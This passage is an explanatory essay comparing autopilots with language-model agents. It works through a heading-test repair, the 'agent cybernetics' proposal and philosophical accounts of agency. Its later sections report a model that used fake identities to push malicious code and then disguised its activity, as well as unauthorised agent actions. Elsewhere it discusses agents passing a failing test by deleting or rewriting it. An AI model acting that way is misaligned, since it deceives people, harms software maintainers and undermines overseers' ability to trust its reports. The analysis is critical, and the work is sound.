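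**Needs.** An autopilot in a hangar loses nothing by being switched off, as Jonas argued about the torpedo. The missile-evasion agent is the most interesting case here because it behaves as if it wanted to survive. Missiles must have hit it many times in billions of simulated missions, but each hit only lowered a score and improved the next version. Avoiding destruction was the agent's task, whereas the pilot in the aircraft needed to avoid it to stay alive.

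People often describe autopilots as somewhere between a controller and an agent. This fits the X-15's system and Autoland if the description specifies which abilities each one has. The X-15's system adapts but cannot plan, while Autoland plans but cannot adapt to a change in its own controls, so neither is closer to being an agent. The description is wrong for heading hold, which meets only the 1943 definition. Route-following is like Autoland, but at a lower level, because it also compares options within limits that people have set.

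"Between the two" describes the learned pilot badly. Its entries under parameters and effects are not intermediate. The phrase also treats the training process and the frozen policy as one system, although Kenton's test classifies them differently and only the policy is in the aircraft.

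## Language-model agents compared with feedback controllers

Like the X-62A's network, a language model normally keeps the same weights after training. It takes in text and produces more text. Engineers turn it into an agent by running it inside a program called a harness, which carries out the actions specified in the model's output and adds the results to the text. This growing text, called the context, contains the goal, the actions so far and the tool results.

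Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, write the loop as a pair of equations. In words:

next action = a choice drawn from policy(context)

new context = update(context, action, result)

The policy stays the same throughout a run, but the agent can still act differently after a failure because the failure is now part of its context.

### Fixing a failing test

Suppose a programmer writing autopilot software types, "The heading test is failing. Please fix it." A test here is a short program that checks whether another program gives the right answer.

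The agent runs the project's twelve tests, and eleven pass. In the twelfth, the setpoint is 10° and the ship's heading is 350°, so the software should report an error of 20° to starboard. It reports −340° instead, which would turn the ship almost a full circle to port. The agent searches the project and finds the function responsible, which subtracts the heading from the setpoint without allowing for the compass going back to 0° after 359°. It edits the function to add 360 to every negative answer and runs the tests again.

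The twelfth test now passes, but a different one fails. With a setpoint of 90° and a heading of 100°, the right answer is −10°, but the edited function gives 350°. The agent works out that the function should add 360° only to answers below −180° and subtract 360° from answers above 180°. It edits the function again, and all twelve tests pass.

Much of this is ordinary error correction. The setpoint is twelve passes, the tests measure the shortfall, and each edit responds to the latest measurement. Wang and colleagues describe code repair the same way, treating the code as the thing being controlled and the list of passes and failures as the feedback signal.

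A controller that received only the number of failures would have detected no change after the first edit, because the count was one both before and after. The agent could use the text of the results, which showed a new failure with a related cause. The General Problem Solver also worked with descriptions of differences, but people had to supply its table of which actions reduce which differences. A language model acquires something like that table in training, for far more kinds of difference than anyone could list.

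The agent also has to interpret the request. It could stop the twelfth test failing by deleting it or by changing its expected answer to −340°, but the programmer presumably wants a ship that turns the right way. The agent has to infer this from a few words and the surrounding code. It also set itself the subgoal of finding the function. It could choose between searching, reading, editing, running a program and asking the programmer a question, whereas a three-term controller can only move the rudder, by an amount that its formula fixes.

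Language-model agents can do much harder tasks than feedback controllers can. As of late 2026, they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If intelligence is the ability to solve new problems by learning, reasoning or planning, these agents have a good deal of it.

Language-model agents would still steer a ship poorly because they are slow. With the proportional and yaw-rate gains of the worked example, the ship becomes unstable if the rudder responds to each reading more than about 5.3 seconds late. A language model that took ten seconds over each step would make the ship swing more and more widely. It would be better for the model to choose the heading and a three-term controller to move the rudder, much as a flight management computer leaves the ailerons to the layers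 below it.

Given enough time, though, an agent could probably correct for a rudder wired backwards, which the three-term law cannot do. Its context would show that the bow went left after an order to go right, and it could then try the opposite order.

### Agent cybernetics

In a thermostat, the temperature moves the switch directly, so a reading always has its effect. A language-model agent receives a test result as more text, and the model may continue with its earlier plan regardless. Wang and colleagues call this feedback blindness. The loop looks closed because the result is in the context, but the next action does not depend on it. An experimenter could check for this by replacing a reported failure with a reported success and seeing whether the next edit changes.

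They also describe goal drift. Over hundreds of edits, an agent may concentrate on getting the current file to compile and gradually lose track of the original request. They argue that engineers have dealt with such faults by trial and error, and that cybernetics can supply the missing theory. Their proposal, which they call agent cybernetics, turns six ideas into rules for agents:

| Idea from cybernetics | Rule for agents |
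| --- | --- |
| Feedback | Make every result affect the next step |
| Requisite variety | Match the variety of the environment in both actions and internal distinctions |
| Homeostasis and ultrastability | Hold to the goal, and revise it only when corrections keep failing |
| The black box | Treat documentation as a guess, and test it with cheap, harmless actions |
| Second-order cybernetics, which includes the observer in the system | Monitor the agent's own reasoning, for example for repeated steps |
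| Channel capacity | Keep in the context only what helps to choose the next action |

Some of the resulting advice is specific. After a failed test, the harness should reject any edit that does not come with a diagnosis naming the test and the cause. Every 20 to 50 steps, it should restate the original request along with what is done, what remains and what is broken. If the same things stay broken across several restatements, the agent should reformulate the goal or ask a person. A command that destroys data should require human approval, however confident the model is.

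The paper reports no experiments. Wang and colleagues' recommendations are falsifiable, as they claim, because someone could run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the compulsory diagnosis. They say that monitoring repeated steps is the most valuable and cheapest improvement, but they have not measured its value or its cost.

Their version of the borrowed theory is also somewhat less precise than the original. Their variety rule requires at least as many distinguishable responses as there are states of the environment. The repaired heading function takes 129,600 possible pairs of whole-degree setpoints and headings and returns only 361 different outputs, yet it is always correct. Ashby's law allows this because it counts only the disturbances that need different responses.

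Wang and colleagues' use of ultrastability departs further from Ashby. The homeostat's outer loop searched for new settings that would bring the magnets back within a fixed limit. In agent cybernetics, the outer loop can change the limit. A homeostat that could change its own limit from 45° to 90° might stop searching while its magnets were still far from the centre. An agent that dropped an awkward test from its goal would be doing much the same. Wang and colleagues guard against this by asking for evidence or human confirmation before a goal changes, but they added that safeguard themselves rather than deriving it from Ashby's theory.

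Wang and colleagues address the objection that larger models will make agent cybernetics unnecessary. They reply that a larger model improves the policy, while cybernetics concerns the loop around it, and they point out that better harnesses have improved agents' performance. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that cybernetics was needed to build the harnesses, since engineers had already built them without it. Wang and colleagues count that as support, because cybernetics explains why the harnesses work, but an explanation found afterwards is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. Maxwell could calculate when a governor would start to oscillate, but agent cybernetics has no comparable formula for when an agent will lose its goal, and most of its thresholds are symbols with no assigned values.

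### Floridi's agency without intelligence

AI researchers often describe agents without assuming that they have a subjective life or bear moral responsibility, as Facal (2026) notes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a conference report. The philosopher Luciano Floridi defends a version of this usage in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023). He argues that language models work statistically on the form of a text to do what people do using its meaning.

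Mroz sets out the fuller theory, which Floridi published in 2025, in a doctoral thesis. Floridi sees a choice between stretching the idea of intelligence to cover machines and stretching the idea of agency to cover things without minds, and he thinks the second is simpler and fits the evidence better. He uses three criteria:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment affect each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its own state without a direct external cause.
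- Adaptability: the system can change its behaviour in response to input or experience.

Agents meet these criteria to different degrees. A river is the most basic kind of agent because it has only interactivity. A dog pursues goals and learns. A smart thermostat has limited autonomy and adaptability, and its designers set its goal. Floridi puts AI systems in a separate class because they adapt by learning from data across many domains, although people still define their goals.

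An ordinary thermostat ranks low on Floridi's scale. It is interactive, since it heats the room and responds to the room's temperature. It is not adaptable, because its rule never changes, and its autonomy is doubtful, because its switch moves only when the temperature changes. It therefore ranks only slightly above a river. A definition of agency that includes rivers excludes almost nothing, so calling something an agent in Floridi's sense is uninformative without specifying which kind. The self-maintenance view is at the opposite extreme. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports that Barandiaran and Almendros applied that view's conditions to current language models and concluded that they are not agents.

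Mroz quotes Floridi's claim that AI has brought "an unprecedented divorce between agency and intelligence". By Floridi's own criteria, the smart thermostat already had agency without intelligence. AI is new in that it succeeds at work that used to require intelligence because only people could do it.

In an interview with Public Seminar (2025), Floridi explained why he does not consider AI systems intelligent. He argued that a person and a dishwasher can both produce clean dishes, so the result does not show how either works. He also imagined a person and an AI system on opposite sides of a transparent screen, assembling a million-piece jigsaw of Raphael's *School of Athens*. The person sees a picture emerge, but the pieces are all white on the machine's side, and it fits them together by shape alone. Like Searle, Floridi holds that the machine handles the form of symbols (syntax) but has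 no access to their meaning.

The dishwasher example shows that different processes can produce the same result, but not which of those processes count as intelligent. The jigsaw is a better argument, but a system that had fitted the white pieces together could not answer a question about the picture. An agent that has repaired the heading function can usually rewrite it for a compass marked in 400 divisions, or explain what the ship would have done before the repair. Matching one set of shapes would not let it apply what it had worked out to other tasks like these.

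Floridi could reply, as Searle did about the robot, that every question and answer is just more symbols. The dispute would then be about understanding. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the abstract of a lecture by Floridi, describes AI systems as able to solve problems "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". Anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to solve new problems will think this description grants AI systems most of what intelligence requires.

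### Agency as something people attribute

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) think that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things, and that it is a mistake to look for it inside the machine. In their view, the attribution makes sense only where people also hold the agent accountable. They cite an experiment in which some users of a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not. They therefore object to describing AI systems as becoming "more agentic", because this treats agency as a quantity inside a model.

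A scheme from the linguistic anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman has been used to examine how AI researchers define agents. Half of it covers flexibility, which is whether an agent controls its behaviour, designs it to achieve something, and anticipates how others will react. The other half covers accountability, which is whether others praise or blame the agent, and whether it has a right or a duty to act as it does.

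Timaite and Castelle graded six definitions from the 1990s, including those of Russell and Norvig, Wooldridge and Jennings, Smithers, and Franklin and Graesser. All six included control and design. Only the definition by the multi-agent researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi included anticipation or any part of accountability, which in his case was obligation. The other five treated agency purely as a property of an individual.

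Giving Wooldridge and Jennings no credit for obligation looks harsh, because their strong notion of agency names it among the mental concepts that people apply to an agent. Timaite and Castelle could answer that an obligation written into a program differs from a duty that other people can enforce. Changing that one grade would not alter the overall pattern.

They think the talk of agents suits the companies that make them, because people may blame an opaque neural network for damage instead of the firm that sold it. They warn that giving AI systems legal personhood would invite "agency washing", in which corporations escape liability for what their products do. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) gives a similar warning but starts from the opposite premise. It treats agency as intrinsic to a system, requiring intentions of its own and a moment of conscious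 decision, and concludes that AI systems lack it because people set their aims from outside.

Some evidence supports the worry about blame. Fourie describes security incidents, disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which AI systems took unauthorised and sometimes illegal actions. Nobody has attributed those actions to any particular agent, whether the company or the developers who set up the tests. Accountability is therefore unsettled, though the incidents do not show that the word "agent" is the cause.

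The best reply to Timaite and Castelle is that attributions of agency can be more or less justified, and the machine's abilities are part of what justifies them. They mention that California granted and then revoked a licence for self-driving vehicles to operate in a limited domain. To make such decisions sensibly, a regulator has to know how the vehicles drive. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers a way to describe such abilities, which Fourie summarises as profiles of autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Timaite and Castelle complain that these profiles rely uncritically on AI researchers' definitions. Even so, a profile can help a regulator decide what to license without implying that the machine should take the blame.

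Fourie's paper also includes a case from Britain's AI Security Institute that shows why the abilities matter. During cyber-security testing, Anthropic's unreleased Mythos 5 model researched a piece of software's maintainers, created several fake identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Maintainers need protection from this behaviour whether or not the model is considered an agent.

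Timaite and Castelle also predicted that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent". They thought the prediction safe as long as it sounded absurd to ask whether users would blame an agent for a failure, or give it a gift and expect one in return. At the end of 2026, the question about gifts still sounds absurd, but agents do a large amount of work, so they evidently could become useful before anyone settled their accountability.

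### The autopilot as a metaphor

An AI agent is like an autopilot in that a person chooses the aim, the machine handles the steps, and the person remains answerable for the result. The pilots over Colorado left Autoland on but watched it and stayed ready to take over, which is a sensible way to supervise a software agent too. MCAS relied on one sensor, and an agent whose only evidence is one set of tests can go wrong in the same way, by continuing to improve a reading that no longer reflects what matters.

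Comparing language-model agents to feedback controllers makes supervising the agents sound easier than it is. A pilot can check the aircraft's heading against the selected heading at a glance, but a programmer who sees twelve tests pass has to read the agent's changes to find out whether it repaired the function or rewrote the test. Pilots can also learn every mode of an autopilot because engineers wrote them all, whereas a language-model agent can behave in ways nobody designed, as Mythos 5 did when it invented a colleague.

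Feedback controllers and software agents also differ in what happens when they are switched off. When a pilot disengages a working autopilot, the aircraft is usually still in a condition that the pilot can fly, but stopping a software agent does not restore a database it has deleted. Wang and colleagues note that some typed commands take effect immediately, with no confirmation and no way to undo them. The supervisor has to approve these commands beforehand, because watching the agent and taking over would be too late.

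The comparison also understates what the agent can do. If the programmer had mistakenly written the twelfth test to expect an error of 20° to port, an agent could point out the mistake and ask what to do, whereas an autopilot given a wrong heading follows it.
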